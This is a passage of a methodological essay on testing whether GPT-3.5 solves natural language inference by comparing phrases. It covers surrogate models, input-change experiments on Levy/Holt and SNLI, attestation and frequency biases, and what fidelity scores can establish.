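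The small SSM's average phrase overlap with GPT-3.5 was 0.423. That is a poor result if a perfect surrogate would have scored 0.9, but a good one if it would have scored 0.5. Nobody measured what a perfect surrogate would score while GPT-3.5 was available, so the SSM's mismatch with GPT-3.5's stated reasons does not show that the two models decide differently.

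## Changing the inputs and comparing the responses

Researchers can study how GPT-3.5 decides, without relying on its explanations, by changing part of an input and checking whether the label changes. For example, the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" contradicts the premise about a man inspecting a uniform. If the premise becomes "A man naps on a bench", a model that compares the two activities should switch to entailment, while one that relies on the word "sleeping" should still answer contradiction.

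A fixed test set would hardly distinguish these two models. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words that hint at the label in about 134,000 SNLI training pairs. The word "sleeping" occurs in 1,747 of the hypotheses, and 84% of those are contradictions. If the comparing model were always right and the shortcut model differed from it only on "sleeping", they would disagree only on the other 16%, which is about 0.2% of all the pairs. A researcher can create as many disagreements as needed by changing the premises.

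### GPT-3.5 on Levy/Holt

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, ran such tests on text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Braun and Kunz studied. Most of their experiments used the Levy/Holt dataset, in which each premise and its hypothesis name the same two things and differ only in the predicate, the words that relate them. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice".

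McKenna and colleagues used only pairs of statements where the entailment holds in one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse. The test set has 1,784 items, half of them entailments. They gave GPT-3.5 four worked examples, had it choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and counted the last two together as "not entailed".

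They also asked GPT-3.5 whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it the premise. If GPT-3.5 answered true, they called the hypothesis *attested*, meaning that something like it probably appeared in the training text. This measure is indirect because OpenAI has not published that text. *Attestation bias* is a model's tendency to answer "entailed" because the hypothesis is attested, regardless of the premise.

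### Replacing the premise's predicate

In one test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise's predicate with a random one from another premise and kept the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not. The new predicate had to apply to the same types of thing, here a person and a place. Nearly all the resulting pairs should be "not entailed".

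With the changed premises, GPT-3.5 still wrongly answered "entailed" for 41.3% of the pairs with attested hypotheses, which it had already called true, and 18.8% of the others. This error was therefore 2.2 times as likely when the hypothesis was attested. With the original premises, GPT-3.5 answered "entailed" for 77.6% and 63.6% of the pairs, respectively, so it did respond to the premise.

Some of these answers were correct, because a random premise can happen to entail the hypothesis. McKenna and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were entailed and another 3.8% were unclear. The published rates imply that about three quarters of the hypotheses were attested. Even if all the entailed and unclear pairs had attested hypotheses and GPT-3.5 answered "entailed" to every one, its error rate on the remaining pairs with attested hypotheses would be about 28%, still well above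 18.8%.

Telling the model to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. The rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio stayed at 2.2. Two other language models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, had similar ratios of 1.9 and 2.0. Both were trained only to predict text, so the bias probably doesn't come from human feedback.

A weakness of this comparison is that the attested and unattested hypotheses are different sentences. Attested ones might, for example, use more general predicates, which are easier to entail. A cleaner test would make the same hypothesis unfamiliar without changing its predicate.

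### Replacing the names

McKenna and colleagues changed the names in both sentences, which leaves the correct label unchanged. They tried placeholders, rare names and common names. The rare and common names came from the least and most frequent 5% in a collection of news text. Recall in the table is the share of entailed pairs that GPT-3.5 labeled "entailed". The last two columns are calculated from its precision and recall.

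| Names | Example premise | Recall | All "entailed" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 92.3% | 74% | 68% |
| Placeholders | Location X exports tons of food Y | 75.7% | 58% | 68% |
| Rare | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 66.5% | 51% | 66% |
| Common | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 55.3% | 40% | 65% |

GPT-3.5 answered "entailed" much less often after the names changed, whether that answer was right or wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy fell by only about three percentage points, which hides how much its answers changed.

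McKenna and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 uses names to retrieve statements it has memorized. Common names lowered recall more than rare ones, so they also suggest that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. GPT-3.5 may also detect more easily that a claim about a well-known place like Helsinki is false, and so avoid answering "entailed". That would still be a judgement about the hypothesis alone. This explanation can't account for the placeholder result, though, because "location X exports food Y" is neither true nor false.

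### Rare and common predicates

GPT-3.5 also tended to answer "entailed" when the premise's predicate was rarer than the hypothesis's, which McKenna and colleagues call *relative frequency bias*. They estimated how common each predicate was from Google's counts of phrases in books, and left out the third of pairs where the two frequencies were closest. To keep GPT-3.5 from answering from memory, they combined random premises with placeholder names. With these changes, it called only two hypotheses true. False "entailed" answers were 1.8 times as likely when the premise's predicate was rarer.

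This bias often leads to the correct answer. "X whispers to Y" entails "X talks to Y", and general words like "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones like "whisper". Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared verbs from WordNet, a database that links specific words to more general ones, and found that the general verbs were about three times as frequent on average. A model could therefore get many directional entailments right by checking which predicate is more common.

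### When the bias gives the wrong answer

McKenna and colleagues then divided the original pairs by whether attestation alone would give the correct label. It does for the premise "Google bought YouTube" and the hypothesis "Google owns YouTube", because the hypothesis is well known and the premise entails it. It gives the wrong label when the two are swapped, because the hypothesis is still well known but owning a company does not entail having bought it.

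GPT-3.5's score is based on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which measures how well its confidence separates entailed pairs from the rest. The AUC is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the 947 pairs whose labels fit the attestation bias and 10.8 on the 837 whose labels oppose it.

Even a moderate bias toward attestation would push the scores far apart, because attestation is always right in one group and always wrong in the other. The gap therefore does not mean that GPT-3.5 relied almost entirely on memory. With placeholder names, GPT-3.5 no longer called the hypotheses true, but the scores were still 67.1 and 18.8, so part of the gap must come from something else about these pairs, perhaps how general their predicates are.

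### What phrase comparison predicts

Under Braun and Kunz's HGE, GPT-3.5 compares one phrase from each sentence at a time. Whether "Google owns YouTube" is a known fact depends on all three of its phrases together, and no single comparison includes all three, so attestation should make no difference. New names should also make no difference, because "Helsinki" matches "Helsinki" just as "India" matches "India", and the predicates are the same as before. A random predicate should usually leave the hypothesis without support.

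| Test | Prediction from phrase comparison | GPT-3.5's response |
|---|---|---|
| Random predicate in the premise | Few "entailed" answers, whether or not the hypothesis is attested | 41.3% if attested, 18.8% if not |
| New names in both sentences | Same label | Recall fell from 92.3% to between 75.7% and 55.3% |
| Random predicate and placeholder names | Few "entailed" answers, whichever predicate is rarer | 1.8 times as likely if the premise's predicate was rarer |
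| Labels that fit or oppose the attestation bias | Similar AUC | 85.0 if they fit, 10.8 if they oppose |

Braun and Kunz never ran the SSMs on these data. The predictions follow from the structure of the networks, provided that each comparison works as intended. A trained SSM could behave differently, for instance if the vector for an unfamiliar name caused an error in one of its pair networks.

The fall in recall after the names changed is the strongest evidence against the HGE, because only the names differed and the HGE predicts no effect. The frequency result is much weaker evidence, because the HGE doesn't specify how GPT-3.5 classifies a pair of phrases. A model that classified them by which phrase is more common would still be comparing phrases. An SSM might have the same bias if its word vectors carry some information about frequency.

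GPT-3.5 can also rely on memory much less for image captions than for Levy/Holt. "The man is sleeping" describes nobody in particular, so there is no fact for GPT-3.5 to recall. It might compare phrases for captions and use memory for sentences about Google. The HGE as written covers NLI in general, so the Levy/Holt results count against it, but they could be consistent with a version limited to captions.

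### Cues in the hypothesis

In SNLI, a shortcut is more likely to come from *annotation artifacts*, patterns that the crowd workers left in the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the labels right, about the same as Camburu and colleagues' network. Always choosing the most common label would get 34.3% right.

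They traced some of the patterns to the example about two dogs in the workers' instructions. Its entailed hypothesis turns the dogs into "animals" and the field into "outdoors", and many workers wrote entailments the same way. Its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", which is also common. Many photographs show dogs, which probably explains why "cat" is a sign of contradiction. Length is a cue too, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral.

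But a model given both sentences may not use these cues. To find out, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, took pairs that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from an unrelated pair. A model that uses the premise should then change its label to neutral.

They also tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied text, the model changed its label 92.9% of the time when the prompt had no worked examples, but only 62.5% of the time with six, the number in Braun and Kunz's prompt. With six examples, it therefore kept its answer on more than a third of the pairs, although the new premise was about something else. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs had improved with more examples, so again the problem did not show up in accuracy.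 Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized MNLI's labels. On another NLI dataset, RTE, it nearly always changed its answer.

When the premise is replaced, phrase comparison sometimes predicts that the label will stay the same rather than switch to neutral. For example, if the old and new premises both mention a place that conflicts with the hypothesis, the label should remain contradiction. An entailment label that remains after the switch to an unrelated premise is much harder to reconcile with the HGE, so contradiction and entailment need separate scores.

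Swapping premises works poorly on SNLI. Elazar and colleagues examined 50 swapped SNLI pairs and found that only 70% were neutral, because many captions are about a man, a woman or a child. One swap paired a premise about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard with a hypothesis about a person hiking over rough ground. Readers assume both sentences describe the same person, so the pair is a contradiction.

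An uninformative premise avoids this problem. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening." A model that still recovers the original labels must be getting them from the hypotheses. The paper compared "easy" SNLI pairs, which Gururangan and colleagues' classifier had labeled correctly, with "hard" pairs, which it had not. RoBERTa, a language model trained for NLI, recovered 51.4% of the easy labels and 28.1% of the hard ones. Guessing would recover 33.3%.

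With ordinary premises, OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled 96.3% of the easy pairs and 85.6% of the hard pairs correctly. This gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the hard pairs may be more difficult even for a model that compares the sentences properly.

### Which cues reach the SSMs

Braun and Kunz claim that their network cannot pick up such cues, which is true of some cues. The SSMs don't receive the length of the hypothesis, and a purpose such as "to catch a stick" has no slot of its own.

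But many of the words that predict the label are subjects, verbs or locations, and the pair networks receive all three. Besides "sleeping", Proebsting and Poliak list "Nobody" (93% of hypotheses containing it are labeled contradiction) and "couch" (81%).

The networks that compare phrases of different types seem most likely to learn a label from one of these words alone. In both SSMs, one network compares the premise's clothing with the hypothesis's verb. A person's clothing is weak evidence of whether they are asleep, so the most useful thing this network can learn may be how often each verb occurs with each label. Training could reinforce that. A contradiction example needs at least one pair marked as a contradiction, and marking pairs that contain "sleeping" would seldom be penalized, because the word seldom occurs in examples with other labels.

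Anyone can check this by rebuilding the SSMs from the public code and giving them the premise "Something is happening" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". Comparing the two sentences should yield neutral, so an SSM that outputs contradiction has probably learned the cue. To find out which network is responsible, researchers could hold each network's hypothesis phrase fixed, vary the premise phrase, and see whether the output changes.

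The check also matters when GPT-3.5 and an SSM match well. If both used "sleeping" as a shortcut, they would agree more often, but neither would be doing what the HGE describes.

### Newer models

Language models released since GPT-3.5 have similar biases. Cheng and colleagues divided Levy/Holt by whether the more frequent predicate was in the sentence that the label would suggest. Llama-3-70B had an AUC of 84.3 when frequency pointed to the correct label and 70.6 when it pointed to the wrong one. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 73.5 and 65.0. (These are not on the same scale as McKenna and colleagues' figures.)

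Training can reduce one bias while increasing another. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (2025) reports that attestation bias fell substantially after models were trained on inferences that were logically valid but contrary to fact. When Cheng and colleagues trained four models on such data, the gap due to frequency widened in all four. This makes sense because memorized facts don't help with these examples, but the entailed predicate is still usually the more common one.

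*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the name replacements. The researchers wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions, then made ten versions of each text with invented names and altered dates and numbers. They kept the facts in each version consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any question type was 15.7 percentage points.

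When the models got these questions wrong, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real Wikipedia text. Memory must therefore affect them in some subtler way than by supplying a stored answer. Invented names may also just make a text harder to process. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on reasoning questions and 7.0 on questions that only required finding a stated fact. But unfamiliar names can't fully explain GPT-3.5's results on Levy/Holt, because common names lowered its recall more than rare ones.

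Tighidet and colleagues tested question answering, so their results don't measure attestation bias in NLI. But the results suggest that tests of a surrogate for a current model should also include changing names, even when the names are irrelevant to the answer.

### A protocol for input changes

A comparison between a surrogate and a language model could follow these steps:

1. **Choose changes on which rival hypotheses disagree.** For the man inspecting a uniform, one rival to phrase comparison is the "sleeping" shortcut. If the premise becomes "A man naps on a bench", phrase comparison predicts entailment and the shortcut predicts contradiction. Changing the uniform to a coat would be useless, because both predict contradiction.
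2. **Check the changed pairs.** People should label them without knowing the predictions, since a random premise sometimes entails the hypothesis and a swapped caption often contradicts it.
3. **Fix the predictions.** Finish training the surrogate, run it on the original and changed pairs, and save its outputs before looking at the language model's responses. Otherwise, it is too easy to adjust the hypothesis until it fits.
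4. **Measure the noise.** Give the language model each original pair several times, to see how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.
5. **Score the direction of change.** For each changed pair, record whether the probability of entailment rose, fell or stayed within the noise, and check whether the surrogate's did the same. Do this for contradiction too.

Scoring the direction in which the output changes gives a surrogate credit for responding to a changed input as GPT-3.5 does, even if the two models started from different labels. Probabilities are better than labels for this, as they were in Siegel and colleagues' test of explanations.

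Agreement should be scored separately for changes that the surrogate predicts will matter and changes that it predicts will not. Suppose it predicts that 20 of 100 changes will lower the probability of entailment and that 80 will have no effect. The language model's probability falls on all 20, but also on 40 of the 80. Agreement is 100% on the first set and 50% on the second, a difference hidden by the overall figure of 60%. The 40 unpredicted falls are the most informative result because they mean that the language model responds to something the surrogate leaves out. GPT-3.5's response to new names was a failure of this kind.

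Researchers could still carry out part of this protocol for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has retired, because McKenna and colleagues published its outputs. They could train an SSM on sentences about named things, since one trained on captions would have learned little about exports or medicines. They could then save its predictions for the altered Levy/Holt pairs and compare them with GPT-3.5's answers from 2023.

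## What a weak similarity result establishes

Braun and Kunz's test assumes that if GPT-3.5 solves NLI by comparing phrases, a surrogate that compares phrases should give similar labels and explanations. Neither SSM did. But this assumption holds only if several others are true, so the result alone doesn't count heavily against the hypothesis that GPT-3.5 compares phrases.

### Seven assumptions in one test

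For an SSM's explanations to resemble GPT-3.5's, all of the following must hold:

1. GPT-3.5 compares phrases in pairs and combines the results by fixed rules, as the HGE states.
2. The five phrase types, the chosen pairs and the three rules are a correct translation of the HGE into a network.
3. The parser finds the right phrases, and their vectors keep the meaning that matters.
4. Training on sentence labels teaches the networks to classify phrase pairs as GPT-3.5 would.
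5. The templates express the SSM's reasons accurately.
6. The similarity measures give high scores to explanations that cite the same reason.
7. GPT-3.5's explanations reflect what determined its labels.

If we call these A₁ to A₇, the argument has the form

(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ A₇) → high similarity

A low score therefore implies only that at least one of the seven assumptions is false. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, in which a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without identifying the false one.

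The label scores don't involve templates, text measures or GPT-3.5's explanations, so the last three assumptions can't explain why even the small SSM gave GPT-3.5's label on only 55.6% of the pairs. At least one of the first four assumptions must be false, but Braun and Kunz wanted to test only the first.

A low score is weaker evidence against the HGE when the rest of the test is less reliable. Suppose we initially give the HGE a 50% chance of being true, and a false HGE always produces a low score. If a true HGE would produce a high score 90% of the time, a low score reduces the HGE's probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If the SSMs are so poorly built that a true HGE would produce a high score only 30% of the time, a low score reduces it only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 1), or about 41%. Nobody has measured how often the SSMs would produce a high score if the HGE were true.

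Braun and Kunz give two possible reasons for the low similarity. GPT-3.5 may not solve the task as the HGE describes, or flaws in the SSMs may have limited their performance. They assume that both are true. At one point, however, they write that the low alignment suggests the HGE is not very faithful. The scores alone can't support this, because a poor implementation of a correct hypothesis would also produce low scores.

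### Evidence that the build was poor

The SSMs made mistakes that no reasonable reading of the HGE requires, such as failing to detect from the words "a man" that the hypothesis is about a man. Models that other researchers built with similar rules do the task well.

*Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) divides each hypothesis into spans, short runs of words built around noun phrases. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis splits into "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". BERT, a language model much smaller than GPT-3.5, takes the whole premise with one span at a time and predicts whether the span is contradictory or neutral. The label is contradiction if any span contradicts the premise,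 neutral if none does but at least one is neutral, and entailment otherwise. In the example, only "carrying a surfboard" is neutral, so the label is neutral.

This span model labeled 90.33% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 90.77% for BERT without the rules. Its accuracy rose to 90.49% when its training also included the words that people had highlighted in e-SNLI. Without the highlights, it learned about spans only from sentence labels, as the SSMs probably learned about phrases. Even so, when a span contained all the highlighted words, the model gave it the same label as the sentence 84.75% of the time. A model with fixed rules, trained on sentence labels, can therefore perform well.

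A more accurate surrogate would have matched GPT-3.5 more often whether or not the HGE is true. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels on 80.7% of Braun and Kunz's pairs. If the span model kept its 90.3% accuracy on those pairs, both systems would be right, and therefore agree, on at least 80.7 + 90.3 − 100 = 71.0% of them. This is well above the small SSM's fidelity, so much of the SSMs' shortfall could come from being bad at NLI.

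However, the span model supports only part of the HGE. It uses fixed rules, but it compares each span with the whole premise rather than with a phrase from it. It also considers longer spans formed from neighboring ones, and Stacey and colleagues found that it tended to rely on these. They note that its decision about each span is as opaque as any other neural network's, and that words associated with one label may still influence that decision.

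The successor to this model, presented by Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023) in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, splits the premise instead of the hypothesis. A language model breaks the premise into short facts, and a smaller network is trained to compare each fact with the whole hypothesis. The label is contradiction if any fact contradicts the hypothesis, entailment if no fact contradicts it and at least one entails it, and neutral otherwise. Braun and Kunz cite this work as a reason to expect that a revised HGE would match GPT-3.5 much better.

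The researchers tested the fact model on ANLI, a harder dataset whose premises are several sentences long. With the DeBERTa-base network, the fact model scored 60.7%, compared with 58.5% for the same network without the rules and 53.0% for the span model. But the 60.7% relied on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, to write an extra fact from the premise of each test pair to help check the hypothesis. Without these facts, accuracy was 58.4%. GPT-3.5 had therefore already done part of the inference by selecting what was relevant.

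*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) removes the need for a large language model at test time. Its network, JEDI, finds spans in the premise and classifies them in a single pass. It answers contradiction or entailment only if its judgement of the whole pair and its judgement of at least one span both support that label. The spans make JEDI's answers easier to trace, but they don't account for its accuracy. With the larger DeBERTa network, it scored 65.6% on ANLI using both kinds of judgement, 59.7% using only the spans, and 68.2% using only the whole pair.

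| Model | What it compares | Dataset | Accuracy | Baseline without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Matched phrases, with sentence context | SNLI | 84.53% | 90.77% |
| Span model | Hypothesis span with whole premise | SNLI | 90.33% | 90.77% |
| Fact model, large network | Premise fact with whole hypothesis | ANLI | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| JEDI, large network | Premise span with whole hypothesis, plus the whole pair | ANLI | 65.6% | 68.1% |

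Unlike all four models, the SSMs' networks have access to only one isolated phrase from each sentence, which is why they received "tries to get himself into shape" as "get". The flaw may be in how the SSMs were built, since a better network could represent each phrase in context. But if the HGE means that phrases are compared without context, the flaw may be in the hypothesis itself. The HGE's wording allows either reading.

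### Evidence against the hypothesis

GPT-3.5 may not use such rules, even though they can solve the task. Its answers on Levy/Holt changed when only the names changed, and comparing phrases does not predict that change.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested the rules more directly on a later chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They used a language model to break 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into 3,263 short statements called atoms. The atoms for "two men cut grass by hand" include "There are two people who are men" and "The method of cutting grass is by hand". The chat model labeled each full premise-hypothesis pair, then labeled each atom against the same premise. They then checked whether the labels were consistent. Entailment requires every atom to be entailed, contradiction requires at least one contradicted atom, and neutral requires at least one neutral atom and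 no contradicted ones.

The model's atom judgements fit its direct label for 74.4% of the pairs. The rate was 90.9% when the model had labeled the full pair neutral, 70.4% for entailment and 64.2% for contradiction. Labels derived from the atom judgements were correct 74.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the direct labels. If the model had derived its direct labels from these same atom judgements, the two would always have fit.

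This doesn't refute the rules, because the model may judge an atom differently when it stands alone. Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 inconsistent cases from GPT-4o and found several causes of this kind. Some atoms have unusual wording, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich". Splitting a sentence can also make it unclear whom each atom refers to, and several weak hints may settle a label only when they appear together. Small error rates would be enough to cause the mismatches. With about 3.3 atoms per hypothesis, a 10% chance of misjudging each one would cause a mismatch in about 29% of entailments, close to the observed 29.6%.

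The chat model's mistakes provide some evidence for the rules. When its direct label was wrong, its atom judgements led to the same wrong label 46.9% of the time, compared with about 13% expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated. Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous pairs, where a sensible reader could reject the official label both times.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with the rules for facts. When Stacey and colleagues had it judge each fact separately, the resulting labels were right on 42.8% of ANLI. Other researchers had reported 59.4% for the same model on whole pairs, but they used a different prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning.

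Neither experiment used text-davinci-003, but together with the Levy/Holt results, they make it doubtful that the HGE in its simple form describes everything GPT-3.5 does. The evidence that the SSMs were poorly built is stronger, because it comes from the SSMs themselves. Braun and Kunz's guess that both problems contributed is reasonable, but their scores don't show how much each did.

### One sentence, many surrogates

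The two SSMs come from the same sentence, use the same rules and differ only in six comparisons, yet their fidelity differs by about nine percentage points. They also disagree on at least 15% of the pairs, which we can work out from how often each uses each label. Each similarity score therefore applies to one way of building the HGE, not to the HGE itself.

A low score for two networks leaves the other possible networks untested. The choice of which phrase pairs to compare allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, different networks, and many of them would be defensible, though most would be silly. Choices about phrase types, word vectors and rules add more.

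Supporters of a false hypothesis about how GPT-3.5 decides can blame each weak result on how the surrogate was built and try another. With enough attempts, one surrogate may match GPT-3.5's outputs by luck. Researchers should therefore choose a surrogate using one set of sentence pairs and report the chosen one's score on a separate set.

Braun and Kunz suggest that future work estimate how much uncertainty the wording of an HGE adds, but they don't say how. One way would be to give the same HGE to several teams, have each build a surrogate independently, and report the spread of scores. If the surrogates disagree with each other as much as they disagree with GPT-3.5, the HGE is too vague to test.

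### The missing control

To find out what score a true match would earn, Braun and Kunz could have replaced GPT-3.5 with a system known to follow the HGE:

1. Write a program that compares phrases and applies the rules, using phrase relations that people have labeled. Wu and colleagues released a set of such labels, which would be a start.
2. Have the program label sentence pairs and state which phrases decided each label. Use a language model to reword these statements so that they read like GPT-3.5's explanations.
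3. Treat the results as if they were GPT-3.5's. Build and train an SSM as before, then calculate the same scores.
4. Repeat the comparison with a program known not to follow the HGE, such as a classifier that reads only the hypothesis.

Suppose the program that follows the HGE gets a kappa of 0.40 and the one that doesn't gets 0.30. We could then learn almost nothing about GPT-3.5 from the small SSM's kappa of 0.339. If the two programs instead got 0.85 and 0.30, the same 0.339 would be strong evidence that GPT-3.5 does not follow the HGE, at least as this program implements it.

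The control could also help locate a fault. Researchers could correct the parser's phrases by hand and see how far the scores rise, or put false reasons in 40% of the program's explanations and see how far the scores fall. None of this requires access to GPT-3.5, so anyone could still do it.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. Their system, AutoCog, uses language models to propose theories of how people make decisions, write each theory as a program and design experiments to test it. The task is to choose between two products, given several experts' ratings and how reliable each expert is.

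AutoCog was tested on simulated choices from known strategies before it was used to study people. One strategy follows the most reliable expert who prefers one product over the other, another counts the experts on each side, and a third weights each rating by the expert's reliability. AutoCog always started with two incorrect theories and had five cycles of experiments to find the true one.

When the simulated choices contained no noise, the best theory from each run predicted how often each product would be chosen with a mean squared error of 0.0025. The error was 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.0006 for the true strategy when simulated again. A language model then scored the decision rule in each final theory against the true rule, giving 1 for the same rule, 0.5 for a recognizable variant and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score over all final theories, including the weaker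 one from each run, was 0.70. It fell to 0.60 when coin flips replaced half of the choices and to 0.53 when they replaced three quarters.

In the control with very noisy data, AutoCog's theories scored about 0.53 even though one of the known strategies had produced the choices. A similar score in another noisy test would therefore not show that the true strategy was missing. AutoCog also had difficulty with two unusual strategies, relying on a single expert and going against the majority, and needed 20 cycles to find theories that behaved like them.

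A control can't guarantee that a program expresses the theory attached to it. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether a program runs and predicts the data, but not whether it implements the verbal theory. The same gap exists between the HGE and the SSMs.

### A hypothesis that covers part of the behavior

The HGE could also be right about some sentence pairs and wrong about others. Braun and Kunz use the term "e-recall" for the share of a language model's behavior that a hypothesis covers.

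The term comes from *Two Kinds of Recall* (Goldberg, 2023), which compares hand-written patterns with systems that learn from data. Goldberg distinguishes d-recall (diversity) from e-recall (exhaustiveness). For example, a program that searches for statements of where people were born has high d-recall if it recognizes many different ways of saying this, and high e-recall if it finds nearly every instance of the forms it knows, such as "X was born in Y". Goldberg found that neural methods were significantly better at d-recall, but that patterns were sometimes still substantially better at e-recall.

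An HGE is like a hand-written pattern in that it may describe one kind of decision thoroughly and miss the rest. If it applies to a share c of the inputs, then

fidelity = c × (agreement where it applies) + (1 − c) × (agreement elsewhere)

The small SSM's fidelity of 0.556 could mean that it matches GPT-3.5 moderately well on all kinds of pairs. It could also mean that the two agree 95% of the time on 30% of the pairs and 39% of the time on the rest, since 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.39 is about 0.56. In the second case, the HGE might be a good account of a minority of GPT-3.5's decisions.

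To tell these cases apart, researchers must say in advance where the hypothesis should apply, for example only to pairs whose sentences differ in a single phrase. If they instead define its scope after seeing the results, as the pairs on which the two systems agree, the hypothesis will seem perfect within that scope. They should also report c, because high agreement on a few easy pairs explains little.

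### Findings that would separate the explanations

The following results would help to show why the SSMs matched GPT-3.5 poorly. Some require GPT-3.5 outputs that researchers saved before its retirement.

| Finding | Explanation it would favor | GPT-3.5 outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| An SSM also scores poorly against a program known to follow the HGE | Poor build or poor measures | None |
| An SSM scores well against that program and poorly against one that doesn't follow the HGE | The HGE is wrong about GPT-3.5, or the program follows a different version of it | None beyond the published scores |
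| The SSM's hidden values often differ from human labels for the same phrase pairs | Training failed to teach the intended relations | None |
| Correcting the extracted phrases by hand raises fidelity sharply | Parsing errors | Labels |
| An SSM trained on GPT-3.5's own labels still matches them poorly on new pairs | The HGE is wrong, or the network is a poor translation of it | Labels |
| A more accurate phrase-comparing model matches GPT-3.5's correct labels but not its mistakes | The SSMs were poor solvers, and the HGE remains doubtful | Labels |
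| Surrogates that several teams built independently all match poorly, though each passes the known-answer control | The HGE is wrong | Labels |
| Labels match well but explanations do not | Poor templates, poor text measures or unfaithful explanations from GPT-3.5 | Labels and explanations |
| Agreement is high on a kind of pair chosen in advance and near chance elsewhere | The HGE covers only part of GPT-3.5's behavior | Labels |

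## What a close match would establish

Even if a better surrogate had given GPT-3.5's label on nearly every pair, that would not by itself show that GPT-3.5 compares phrases. In Braun and Kunz's data, the human labels matched GPT-3.5's on 80.7% of the pairs, far more than either SSM's did, and the human explanations were closer to GPT-3.5's on all three text scores, but this agreement doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 decides as the annotators do.

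### Agreement from being right

Many of the human labels came from a different process than GPT-3.5's. SNLI crowd workers started with a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, while GPT-3.5 started with both sentences and produced a label. Where five people voted on a pair, the gold label was the majority vote, so it doesn't record any one person's thinking.

The surrogate and GPT-3.5 give the same labels mainly because both are usually right. A surrogate that always gave the human label would have a fidelity of 0.807 no matter how it worked, so any score up to that level could come from accuracy alone.

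Above that level, a surrogate must reproduce some of GPT-3.5's departures from the human labels. With a fidelity of 0.90, it would have to match GPT-3.5 rather than the human label on at least 9.3% of all pairs, about half of those where GPT-3.5 and the human label disagree. That would be better evidence that the two models have something in common, but they might share only a tendency. For example, GPT-3.5 often answered entailment where people chose neutral. A surrogate could do the same because its designers set a low threshold for entailment, whatever comparisons it made first.

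### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two kinds of match between systems, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to current AI. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. Quicksort and Mergesort are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

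A high fidelity score does not establish even weak equivalence, because it covers only a sample of inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this "empirical fidelity" with functional equivalence, where the surrogate gives the original model's answer for every input in a chosen domain. To conclude from a high score that the surrogate and GPT-3.5 share a process, we would have to infer first that their labels match on all captions, and then that they reach those labels by the same steps. Testing more pairs helps only with the first inference.

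We shouldn't expect full strong equivalence from a readable surrogate. Richardson and colleagues similarly think that brains and transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are unlikely to run the same algorithm. They propose a looser standard based on features of the process, such as trial and revision. An SSM and GPT-3.5 don't share basic operations either. For the HGE to be true, GPT-3.5 would only have to make the intermediate judgements about phrases and derive its label from them, however its network did this.

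Aspects of a system's behavior other than its answers, such as timing, can reveal something about its algorithm. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although it adds both equally fast, and why it is especially quick with the logarithm of 1. The explanations depend on the calculator's method, including whether it has some results stored in advance. Timing would have helped little with GPT-3.5, because a transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes.

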